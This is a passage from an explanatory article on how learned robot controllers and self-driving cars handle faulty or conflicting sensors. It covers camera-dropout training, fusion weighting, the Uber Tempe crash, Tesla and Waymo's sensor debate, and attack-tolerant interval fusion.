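The scale γ depends only on the body readings, not on the image. A robot that is trotting calmly gets the same γ whether its camera is clear or covered with mud, although the memory network may still respond to the mud. The scale reflects how useful vision tended to be in training, given how the body was moving.

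### Practising without the camera

The most direct way to stop a network from depending on an input is to remove that input at random during training. Wang and colleagues did this with PROOF's teacher by setting its visual features to zero in about 40% of episodes on ordinary terrain, so it also had to learn to walk blind. While training the student, they corrupted its depth images in bursts of 0.1 to 5 seconds, and the teacher demonstrated blind walking during each burst.

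PROOF also has a gate, but trains it differently from ANYmal's. Each moment in the training data is labelled clean or corrupted, and the gate learns to predict the label, so it acts as a fault detector, at least for the faults in its training. It either passes the visual features or removes them completely. It closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8, which prevents it from switching rapidly back and forth.

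To find out which part mattered, the team tested three versions in simulation on five kinds of ordinary terrain, with severely corrupted images. The full version succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes, depending on the terrain. A version with the same teacher but no gate succeeded in 73% to 96%. The version whose teacher had never trained blind had a 0% success rate on every terrain.

So the fallback skill mattered far more than the gate, because rejecting a bad camera helps only if the robot has learned to walk without one. The test left out gaps and high platforms because a robot can't safely jump a gap it can't see, which also makes wrongly rejecting a good camera more serious on that terrain. During jumps, the gate wrongly marked clean images as corrupted on 0.4% of control steps. At 50 steps a second, that averages one error every five seconds, although the errors may well come in clusters.

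*CAP* (2026) measures what a controller can lose through such rejection. Its controller for a two-legged robot tries to repair bad depth images instead of discarding them. One part of the network receives a corrupted image and learns to reconstruct the clean one. Training sometimes zeroes the repaired features passed to the walking part, sometimes adds noise to them, and sometimes swaps them with those of another simulated robot. According to the paper, the walking part could otherwise rely so heavily on these features that it would hardly learn to use body sensing.

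A controller that switches to blind walking when its images look too unfamiliar succeeded in 93.6% of simulated trials with clean images, compared with 99.6% for CAP. When the images were noisy but still usable, its success rate fell to 20.1%, while CAP's was 97.9%. The switching controller still climbed stairs in 80.6% of the noisy trials, but it failed every trial on platforms, gaps and hurdles, where a blind robot cannot succeed. Switching to blind walking on these obstacles was a wrongful override, because the depth images still contained enough information to cross them.

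The gap exaggerates the difference between the designs, because CAP had trained with heavy noise and the switching controller with only ordinary sensor noise. Without its heavy-noise training, CAP scored 89.2% on the noisy images, which suggests that training accounts for a modest part of the gap.

Training with failed sensors can also outperform hand-written rules. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* reports that when perception failed, a policy for ANYmal trained with compromised perception had a success rate over 30% higher than rule-based planners. The policy can learn to react to a bump or a missing foothold that the camera didn't show, while a planner built around the camera's map may have no rule for these cases.

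### Faults that were not in the training

All this training depends on someone thinking of the faults in advance. Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested how well practice with one fault prepares a robot for another. They trained the same kind of network five times, once on clean depth images and once on each of four faults, and then tested every version on all of them. Their own controller, REDACT, trained on clean images only. The table gives success rates in simulation:

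| Trained on | No fault | Random wrong pixels | Noise everywhere | Missing patches | Hanging vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86% | 9% | 37% | 4% | 38% |
| Random wrong pixels | 91% | 87% | 84% | 13% | 47% |
| Noise everywhere | 88% | 66% | 86% | 17% | 41% |
| Missing patches | 78% | 36% | 72% | 69% | 41% |
| Hanging vine | 88% | 2% | 25% | 4% | 83% |
| REDACT, clean images | 96% | 91% | 93% | 48% | 66% |

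Training on either of the two faults that scatter errors across the whole image also helped the network handle the other. It helped little with missing patches or a vine in front of the lens. A network trained on the vine handled random wrong pixels worse than one trained on no faults. These were the most severe settings tested, with errors beyond what a typical sensor produces, so the table is a better guide to how the methods rank under stress than to how often a robot would fall in normal use.

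REDACT's gate works much like the voting on an airliner, but it compares parts of a single image. The network divides the image into 24 cells, and each cell predicts the same summary of the whole scene. The gate compares each prediction with the median of the other 23 and drops the cell if the difference exceeds a limit that 99% of clean readings stay within. It therefore wrongly drops about one cell in every four clean frames, which does little harm with 23 others left. If it flags more than 18 cells, it removes only the worst six, so the robot always has part of the image to use.

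Because the limits come from clean images, nobody has to list the possible faults. But like other voting schemes, the gate can miss a fault that affects every input. A vine covers only a few cells, which then disagree with the rest, and switching the gate on raised the success rate with the vine from 39% to 66%. Evenly spread noise affects every cell, and therefore the median, and the flag count separated frames with such noise from clean ones no better than chance. REDACT still succeeded in 93% of the trials with this noise, and did about as well with the gate off, so its tolerance for noise must come from other parts of the network.

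PROOF's gate, which learned from labelled faults, has a different weakness, in that it misses more faults when they are unlike its training examples. It failed to flag 3% of corrupted moments when the fault resembled those in its training, and 24% when the team introduced stripes and oval reflections. On a real robot, with five trials per condition, PROOF never failed on flat ground and almost never failed on stairs when the operator covered the camera, shone a torch at it or waved a mirror. With artificial motion blur, however, it succeeded on stairs in only three out of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two out of five at 1 metre per second. The blur mixes each image with earlier ones, so the result may look like a plausible staircase in slightly the wrong place, which a gate trained on blank frames and heavy noise is unlikely to reject.

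A learned controller can fail even when its sensors work correctly. Kirdwichai and colleagues trained REAL's design on their own courses with clean images, and a real robot then cleared plain hurdles in all five trials. When they stood cardboard pillars beside the hurdles, the robot failed all five trials, steering off the route and often hitting the pillars. The pillars didn't hide the hurdles or block the way, and the camera measured them correctly, but they were unlike anything in the training.

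No test of the camera's health could have prevented this. REDACT cleared the same hurdles in all five trials, and the simulated results suggest this was because of how it was trained. The team had repeatedly hidden parts of the visual features for several frames at a time during training. Without this, REDACT's success rate beside simulated pillars fell from 64% to 5%, while switching off its gate lowered it only to 58%. Hiding features seems to have taught the network to use whichever parts of the scene it could, even when no part was missing.

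### Ignoring an input, and trusting one without question

A network can also learn to neglect an input that it needs. *ReGATE* (2026), on humanoid robots that handle objects, warns that a policy may favour compact body readings over the visual features that show where the object is. The likely cause is that training strengthens whichever input reduces the error most easily, and once the error is small, it provides little signal for learning to use the other input. ReGATE trains the depth features to predict shapes and contacts before degrading the images, so vision is already informative when the network first has a reason to discount it.

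A robot that walks just as well with its camera covered may have an excellent fallback, or it may never have used the camera. The result means little without a test on a task that needs vision, which can distinguish the two cases. The KiVi tests include such a task, a high platform. KiVi succeeded in all five attempts at it, while the controller without vision failed all five, even though it handled tall grass as well as KiVi did.

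There is less evidence about faults in the body sensors. In ANYmal and PROOF, the gate multiplies only the visual features. REAL scales vision according to the body readings, never the reverse, and ReGATE always keeps its body-sensing pathway active. Liu and colleagues tested only the loss of vision because a complete loss of body sensing makes the motors stop.

That is a reasonable safeguard against complete loss, but a partial fault could be harder to catch. If a knee sensor reads 10° wrong on a robot with a 30-centimetre lower leg, the calculated position of the foot is off by about 5 centimetres. REAL's training varied the joint readings by at most 0.01 radians (about 0.6°), far less than this fault. The leg and camera readings would conflict, much as they do in snow, and a network that had learned from snow might wrongly discount the camera. HAKUTO-R's hand-written rule similarly treated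 every large disagreement as a rangefinder fault.

REAL treats one quantity derived from body sensing, the robot's speed, as uncertain. A network estimates the speed together with a variance, which an extended Kalman filter uses as its measurement noise covariance, R. When the feet slip or leave the ground, the variance rises and the filter relies more on the inertial unit. Adding the filter reduced the typical speed error by about 18%. Brunner, Miki and colleagues apply a similar idea to the whole belief state. They point out that learned controllers often act overconfidently because they ignore the uncertainty in their own predictions. Their training teaches the controller to estimate that uncertainty and move more cautiously when it is high.

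Controllers learn such estimates in training, so an estimate may be too low for a fault that the training never included. Wang and colleagues caution that the uncertainty in PROOF is only a relative signal. It helps determine when the gate closes, but an operator could not read it as the probability that the camera is wrong.

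## How do self-driving cars handle disagreement between cameras, radar and lidar?

When a self-driving car's cameras fail, it has to stop unless it has another sensor that works at a distance. Many self-driving cars therefore also carry radar and lidar, and their software has to decide what to do when one sensor detects a pedestrian and another detects nothing.

### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | Measures directly | Measures poorly or has to infer | What degrades it |
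|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Direction, colour and brightness, including signs and traffic lights | Distance and speed | Darkness, glare, fog, dust, a dirty lens |
| Lidar | Distance to many points, and so three-dimensional shape | Colour and printed text | Thick fog, heavy rain and spray, which scatter its light |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the car | Fine shape and sideways movement | Stray reflections, for example from metal structures |

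Radar works out speed from the Doppler shift, which depends only on movement along the line between the sensor and the object. If a pedestrian directly ahead walks straight across the road, their walking adds almost no movement along that line, so their Doppler speed is almost the same as a lamp post's. A camera or lidar has to detect the crossing from the change in position over time.

Two correct readings can seem to conflict, as with the robot in tall grass. If a bus has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its back, a camera may detect a cyclist where the lidar detects a flat panel, and the software has to work out that the object is a bus.

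### One merged picture or several separate ones

Engineers can combine the sensors in two basic ways. The first is to feed them all into a single network. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports a talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, co-CEO of the robotaxi company Waymo, described this design. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, which turns raw data into numerical features, and the software fuses the features into one view of the world. The second is to give each sensor its own detector, which produces a list of objects, and compare the lists in a later step.

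Merging the sensors' data makes better use of weak evidence than comparing separate lists of detected objects. Suppose the odds of a pedestrian at some spot are 1 to 10 before any readings, and the camera and the lidar each pick up a faint trace that makes a pedestrian six times as likely. Either trace alone raises the probability to about 38%, while the two together raise it to 78%. If each detector reports only objects above 50%, both lists will be empty and the comparison will wrongly show that the sensors agree the road is clear. A network that merges the data could report the pedestrian.

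But merging can hide a conflict. A merged network may report a pedestrian with 60% confidence whether both sensors provided moderate evidence or the lidar provided strong evidence and the camera none. With separate lists, the second case shows up as an object on only one list, and the software can record the conflict or slow the car down. Engineers can recover some of this information from a merged network by running it again without one sensor's data, but that takes extra computing time and is useful only if the network still works without that data.

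When each sensor produces a separate list of detections, the software has to decide which ones refer to the same object. If the camera places a car 40 metres ahead and the radar places one at 46 metres, there may be one car or two.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs learned features and a list of objects that other software can check while the car is driving. Some companies go further towards a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The purest form of this design has no list of objects, so a conflict between sensors may be visible only in the car's steering.

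Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer that checks every path the main system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. This layer can stop the car from hitting a pedestrian on the object list, but not one whom the fusion step has already discarded, unless the layer has its own view of the road. Waymo's two descriptions don't specify whether it does.

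### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has long argued for processing sensor data in separate channels. In its True Redundancy design, one channel uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each must be able to model the surroundings by itself.

One reason to keep the channels separate is that they are easier to test. Suppose each one makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both channels will make one in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. To confirm the first rate with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 hours of driving without a dangerous error. To confirm the second directly on a merged system, they would need about 300 million. But the calculation is too optimistic if errors share a cause, as with the airliner probes. If one error in a hundred affects both channels,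 for example because a van almost completely hides a child, the combined rate is closer to one in a million hours.

A car with two channels also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and falsely detects one every 1,000 miles. If the car brakes when either channel detects an obstacle, it misses only one obstacle in a million but brakes unnecessarily about every 500 miles. If it brakes only when both do, it almost never brakes unnecessarily but misses about one obstacle in 500. A third channel and a majority vote would make both errors rare.

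Voting works for yes-or-no questions, but three channels may place the edge of a lane in three slightly different positions, with no majority. Mobileye handles this with an arrangement called primary-guardian-fallback. The primary system produces an answer, and the guardian only checks whether it is acceptable. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback system's answer.

| Which part is wrong | What happens | Result |
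|---|---|---|
| Primary | Guardian rejects it, car uses the fallback | Correct |
| Guardian | Guardian rejects a good answer, car uses the fallback | Correct |
| Fallback | Guardian accepts the primary | Correct |
| Primary and guardian | Guardian accepts a bad answer | Wrong |
| Guardian and fallback | Guardian rejects a good answer, car uses a bad one | Wrong |
| Primary and fallback | Guardian rejects the primary, car uses a bad answer | Wrong |

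Any one of the three parts can therefore fail without causing an error, as long as they have different weaknesses. A guardian that relies on the same cameras as the primary system, for example, may fail to catch that system's mistakes. The second row shows a wrongful override, which does no harm as long as the fallback is sound.

### A weighting rule in numbers

Most companies don't publish how their software weights conflicting sensors. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, give an explicit formula for a research system called InfoCoordiBridge. The system starts with four lists of objects: one from lidar, one from radar, one from cameras, and one from BEVFusion, a network that merges cameras and lidar. Hand-written rules then match the lists and combine them. For each property of an object, such as its position, a source gets the weight

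weight = m × r × q × u × η

and the software scales the weights to add up to 1. Here m is a fixed preference for certain sensors, such as lidar for position and radar for speed. The factor r is the source's past reliability, q its confidence in this detection, and u reflects its uncertainty. The last factor, η, measures agreement with the current estimate x̄, whose standard deviation is σ̄. For a single number x, such as distance,

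η = exp(−(x − x̄)² / σ̄²)

After each frame, the software updates the reliability:

new r = β × old r + (1 − β) × s

where s is 1 if the source passed a consistency check, 0.5 if it looked suspicious and 0 if it failed. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes.

Suppose the lidar data arrive 0.2 seconds late while the car is closing on stopped traffic at 15 metres per second. The lidar then places the nearest car 43 metres away when it is really 40 metres away. BEVFusion also uses the lidar, so assume it makes the same error. Those two sources set the system's starting estimate. Only the radar gives the correct distance of 40 metres.

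This example uses invented values: m is 0.5 for the lidar, 0.3 for BEVFusion and 0.2 for the radar; r, q and u start equal; and every standard deviation is 1 metre. The table shows the results for this delay and two shorter ones. In every row, the radar is right and the other two sources read 43.

| Radar reading, and true distance | Agreement factor η for the radar | Radar's final weight | Distance the car uses |
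|---|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 0.37 | 8% | 42.9 m |
| 41 m | 0.018 | 0.5% | 43.0 m |
| 40 m | 0.0001 | 0.003% | 43.0 m |

The radar's weight falls as the other sensors' readings get further from the true value. Without the agreement factor, the radar would keep a weight of 20%, and the estimate in the bottom row would be 42.4 metres.

The agreement factor also penalizes noisy sensors, because it uses only the variance of the current estimate and, unlike the innovation test in a Kalman filter, ignores the sensor's own noise. If a working radar has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre, they typically differ by about 2.2 metres, and η is then less than 1%.

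The reliability factor adds to the penalty. Despite its name, it measures agreement with the current estimate, so the rule counts the same disagreement twice. Suppose β is 0.9, every source starts with a reliability of 0.9, and the radar fails the consistency check in each of 20 frames. The radar's reliability drops to 0.11, while the lidar's rises to 0.99 because the lidar agrees with an estimate it helped to set. If the fault then clears, the radar needs about another 20 frames to get back to 0.89, and during those frames it would have less influence in any new disagreement.

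Two other rules limit this effect. The system marks a property as ambiguous if any source's value is too far from the fused value. With a 99% threshold, it would flag the 3-metre gap in the bottom row but not the 2-metre gap above it, where the radar has already lost almost all its weight. The system also keeps a lidar or radar detection as a separate object if it is too far from every other detection to match one. An obstacle that only the radar detects therefore stays on the list, but a modest radar correction to an existing object has almost no effect.

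The system does not give camera detections the same protection. If a camera detection matches nothing from the other sensors, the system keeps it as information about the image but does not place an object on the road unless another method supplies the distance. Without that distance, a pedestrian detected only by the camera would not appear as an obstacle.

Liu and colleagues report that, in tests on recorded drives, these rules cut duplicate objects from 25% to 0.7% and correctly resolved 91.7% of conflicts over properties such as an object's type or heading. Simply combining the lists resolved none, almost by definition, since that method doesn't try to. The rules found fewer of the real objects, 89.2% compared with 92.5% for the simple combination, because some were missing or no longer accurate enough to count. The tests did not isolate cases where one sensor was right and the rest were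 wrong.

The rule does have one clear advantage over a learned gate: an engineer can look up which factor removed the radar's reading.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had one lidar, eight radars and ten cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures during the trip. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

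| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
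| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software combined data from the three types of sensor using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and took account of how recent each observation was. The radar estimated the object's speed when it first detected the object. When the lidar detected the object 0.4 seconds later, the software had no tracking history for it and could not determine its speed, so it predicted that the object would stay still.

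After that, the conflict was mostly between successive classifications from the same sensor. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about 3.6 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before the impact. A plot of her positions would have shown that she was crossing. But the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

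When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did nothing for a further second. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The confirmation time on an Airbus serves the same purpose, but a one-second delay is usually safe for an airliner at cruising height, whereas the car travelled about 18 metres towards the woman in that time. The software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the steering wheel just before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

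Besides the delay, the software's own limits restricted braking. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The woman was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph, giving her a much better chance of survival. The software was also designed to brake at its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

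Trained networks probably produced the classifications, but the rules that discarded the history and delayed the braking were hand-written. A learned tracker could make a similar mistake if its memory depended too heavily on the current label, though investigators would find that mistake harder to trace.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other. The brakes also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them, so Uber avoided an arbitration problem by disabling one system.

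After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, removed the one-second delay, and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but at the time it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This shows that the car's sensors had collected enough information to brake earlier. Because Uber wrote the software knowing how the crash happened, the simulation doesn't show how it would handle a different case.

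### "Which one wins?"

Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021. According to Electrek (2025), engineers tried to persuade chief executive Elon Musk to keep it. In an August 2025 post on X, quoted by Teslarati, Musk argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

As the previous examples show, an extra sensor with the wrong weight can make an estimate worse. Removing that sensor also removes the false alarms it causes, but it doesn't make the remaining sensor more accurate. If the camera misses a stopped lorry, a car without radar still has that error but no conflicting reading to reveal it.

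Which sensor should win depends on how likely each one is to be wrong in the conditions at the time. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an obstacle at some point on the road. The radar detects 95% of real obstacles and reports a false one 1% of the time, while the camera reports a false one 0.1% of the time. The camera misses 5% of obstacles in clear weather and 80% in fog. If the errors are otherwise independent, the probability that an obstacle is there works out as follows:

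| Weather | Radar detects an obstacle, camera does not | Camera alone, detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Fog | 7% | 0.08% |

In clear weather, the radar is almost certainly wrong, and braking hard would be a mistake. In fog, a 7% chance of an obstacle is a good reason to slow down. The software has to recognise fog to choose correctly. A camera-only car also has to recognise it, because otherwise it will assume the road is clear whenever the image shows no obstacle.

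Waymo's leadership argued the opposite in August 2026. Dolgov accepted that people drive with only their eyes, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building a driver-assistance product. But for a car that must be much safer than a human driver, Dolgov said, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early" (CleanTechnica, *Waymo CEO*, 2026). Waymo made the same argument that month, calling several types of sensor indispensable.

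In one of Dolgov's examples, a dust storm in Phoenix, the cameras recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. In another, a Waymo car caught a tree branch that its wipers could not remove, and it used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Dolgov says the sensors are "not backups to each other", but in the dust storm the lidar was working almost alone, and the fusion network had to give it more weight than the cameras. Waymo selected these cases, which show that the network can do this but don't show how often it fails.

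Accuracy tests in ordinary conditions give Musk's side some support. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the best network that merged cameras and lidar scored 71.7% on the nuScenes dataset, a public collection of recorded drives, against 64.8% for a camera-only network and 60.3% for a lidar-only one. (The score combines how many objects a network finds and how few false ones it reports.) On Waymo's public dataset, the gain almost vanished:

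| Network | Score on Waymo's dataset |
|---|---|
| Lidar only (CenterPoint) | 68.4% |
| Cameras only (RoPETR) | 69.7% |
| Merged (TransFusion) | 65.1% |
| Merged (BEVFusion, FSF and GraphBEV) | 70.0% each |

One merged network did worse than either single-sensor network, so adding a sensor does not guarantee a better result. However, the networks differ in more than their sensors. The scores are also averages over whole datasets, so the rare conditions in Dolgov's argument barely affect them.

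A test of those conditions would have to corrupt one sensor on purpose and compare the network's score with its score when that sensor is missing. Suppose a merged network scores 70% normally, 60% without its camera and 45% with the camera blinded by glare. Losing the camera's information accounts for 10 points of the drop, and relying on a bad image accounts for the other 15. Musk describes this second harm, and training with faulty images might reduce it, as it did for walking robots.

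### What investigations and crash figures can show

US regulators have examined both kinds of error in Tesla's camera-only system, missing real hazards and braking for imaginary ones.

The first investigation, which is still open, concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, and the software that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and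 in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare. In March, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more incidents. No recall has followed so far.

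The crashes show a weakness of relying on one type of sensor, since radar that still detected a vehicle ahead after the cameras lost it would have been direct evidence that the cameras were impaired. But nine crashes can't show whether removing radar raised the crash rate, because the agency's figures don't include how far these cars drove in fog or glare, or how often similar cars with radar crashed in those conditions. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data kept the agency from consistently identifying all such crashes.

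The second investigation covered "phantom braking", in which 2021 and 2022 Teslas slowed suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. The agency counted 25,900 affected vehicles out of 695,000 (nearly 4%) and no crashes. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road.

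Tesla's removal of radar is the closest thing here to a direct comparison of the two sensor choices, but it does not clearly favour either. Complaints of false braking began rising in November 2021, a few months after the change, and the agency found that the timing of some behaviour in Tesla's data matched the switch to cameras alone. That counts against the idea that removing radar prevents false braking. But Tesla changed its software in early 2022 without restoring radar, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, which rose around the time of a recall and around the time the investigation opened.

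Overall crash figures are even harder to attribute to sensors. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, cites Waymo's own safety report that its cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Electrek also reports that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only the Waymo figure is limited to serious-injury crashes.

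Waymo's record is good evidence that a car can combine three types of sensor without the conflicts making it dangerous. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing its cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel, which contradicts another claim in Musk's post, that sensor conflict was why they could not drive on highways. Waymo's record does not show that cameras alone could never do as well, because its cars also differ from Tesla's in their detailed maps, their separate safety layer and the places they drive.

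Tesla's cars have driven too few driverless miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They had reached 380,000 miles by August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*. Even if those miles included no serious crashes, that record would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 127,000 miles. Human drivers have serious crashes far less often than that.

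## What changes when a sensor is being deceived on purpose?

Judging each sensor by how often it is wrong, as in the fog example, assumes that nobody chooses when the errors happen, but an attacker does. A broken altimeter will often read something absurd, so a rule that rejects any altimeter more than 50 metres from the median will probably catch it. An attacker who controls the altimeter's output and knows the rule can keep it reading 45 metres too high indefinitely. A navigation filter's innovation test has the same weakness.

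Attackers also make redundancy less effective, because it relies on sensors failing independently. Someone who can falsify one probe can probably falsify an identical one, and a single false radio signal can reach every satellite receiver on an aircraft.

Engineers who design against deception therefore often avoid using probabilities. They assume that at most a certain number of sensors are compromised and that those sensors could report anything, then work out what the controller can still infer with certainty.

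### Marzullo's intervals

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method of this kind that later work on attacks has built on. Each sensor reports an interval wide enough to contain the true value whenever the sensor works to its specification. An altimeter accurate to 10 metres that reads 1,000 metres would report [990, 1,010]. A sensor is false if its interval misses the true value. If at most f of n sensors are false, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The fused interval therefore runs from the lowest to the highest point that lies in at least n − f intervals.

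Suppose three sensors report [10, 12], [11, 13] and [20, 22], and f is 1. Only the first two intervals overlap, so the fused interval is [11, 12]. The third interval lies entirely outside it, so that sensor's reading must be false.

If the third interval is instead [12.5, 15], it overlaps the second from 12.5 to 13, so two sensors cover the values from 11 to 12 and from 12.5 to 13. The fused interval is now [11, 13], twice as wide as with the larger error. Values between 12 and 12.5 cannot be right, because only one sensor covers them, but Marzullo's method includes them so that the result is a single interval. Either the first sensor or the third must be false, and the controller can't determine which, because both overlap the fused interval.

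A tiny change in a reading can also make the result jump. If the third interval starts at 13, the fused interval is still [11, 13], but if it starts at 13.01, the fused interval shrinks to [11, 12]. *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition* presents another way to combine intervals that avoids such jumps and has the same worst-case performance.

### How many false sensors the method tolerates

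The fused interval always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are false. Its width depends on how large f is compared with n, and Marzullo proves the following limits:

| Sensors that may be false | Width of the fused interval |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | No wider than the interval of some correct sensor |
| At least a third, but fewer than half | No wider than some sensor's interval, which may be a false one |
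| Half or more | No limit |

A system with three sensors, one of them false, falls in the middle row. If the correct intervals are [10, 12] and [11, 13] and the false one is [0, 100], the fused interval is [10, 13], which is wider than either correct one. A fourth sensor reporting [10.5, 12.5] would narrow it to [10.5, 12.5]. In practice, the controller often has an expected width for each sensor's interval and can reject one that is suspiciously wide, so the middle row is still useful.

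The engineer has to choose f without knowing how many sensors an attacker controls. With f set to 2, the original three intervals give [10, 22], which is safe but too wide to be of much use. Setting f too low is worse. Suppose the true value is 11.5, f is 1, and two false sensors report [20, 22] and [21, 23] while the correct one reports [10, 12]. The fused interval is then [21, 22], and the method flags the correct sensor as false. The same thing happened without an attacker on the A321, where two frozen probes outvoted the third.

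These limits apply to failures that the controller cannot recognise directly. If the controller can detect every failure, for example because failed sensors go silent, Marzullo shows that the method can tolerate the loss of all but one sensor. An attacker who silences a sensor therefore does less harm to the estimate than one who falsifies its readings.

### Experiments on a ground robot

If fewer than half the sensors are false and f is set high enough, the fused interval still contains the true value, but an attacker can widen it. That matters if a controller treats a wide interval as a possible danger. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee studied how to limit this damage in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, assuming an attacker who knows the whole system and wants to stay undetected.

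Corrupting the least precise sensors provably does not make the worst case any worse, because those sensors report wide intervals even when they are correct. An attacker who corrupts the most precise sensors, however, can produce the worst case possible for that number of attacked sensors. Designers should therefore protect their most precise sensors first.

The order in which sensors send their readings also matters. On many vehicles the sensors share one communication line, so an attacker who controls a sensor that sends late can adjust its reading to the others. Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors send first. They simulated three LandShark robots (uncrewed ground vehicles) driving in line at 10 mph, each with two wheel sensors, a satellite receiver and a camera to measure speed. One sensor was under attack. The software raised an alarm if the fused interval reached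 9.5 or 10.5 mph. Every alarm was false, and the table gives the share of runs with a "too fast" alarm, then with a "too slow" one.

| Order of sending | Current readings only | With earlier readings too |
|---|---|---|
| Most precise first | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Random | 5.2% and 5.6% | 4.9% and 4.8% |
| Least precise first | 15.3% and 16.8% | 3.0% and 2.6% |

On a real LandShark with one wheel sensor under attack, the fused speed interval averaged 0.40 metres per second wide when the most precise sensor sent first, and 0.65 when the least precise did. On average, sending the most precise first was never worse in any of the configurations the team calculated, though it isn't better for every set of readings. It also needs no extra hardware.

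It is harder to tell an attack from an ordinary brief fault, such as a wheel slipping on snow or a satellite receiver passing through a tunnel. If the software treats every such fault as an attack, it will keep excluding good sensors. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) gives each sensor an allowance of bad readings based on its normal behaviour. In one setting, a wheel sensor could have 11 bad readings out of 50 and the satellite receiver nine. If the two sensors' intervals of possible values fail to overlap in more than 20 of 50 readings, at least one sensor has exceeded its allowance. When at most one of three sensors is under attack, a sensor that conflicts too often with both of the others must be the one under attack.

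The team recorded 17 drives with three speed sensors, each giving ten readings a second, and added errors to one sensor at a time. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm. The check in the first row uses Marzullo's intervals and treats any sensor outside the fused interval as compromised.

| Check | No attack | Constant error of 0.8 m/s | Random error up to 0.8 m/s | Error chosen to stay hidden |
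|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round of readings | 0.06% | 63% | 5% | 0% |
| 10 readings (1 second) | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36% | 0.5% |
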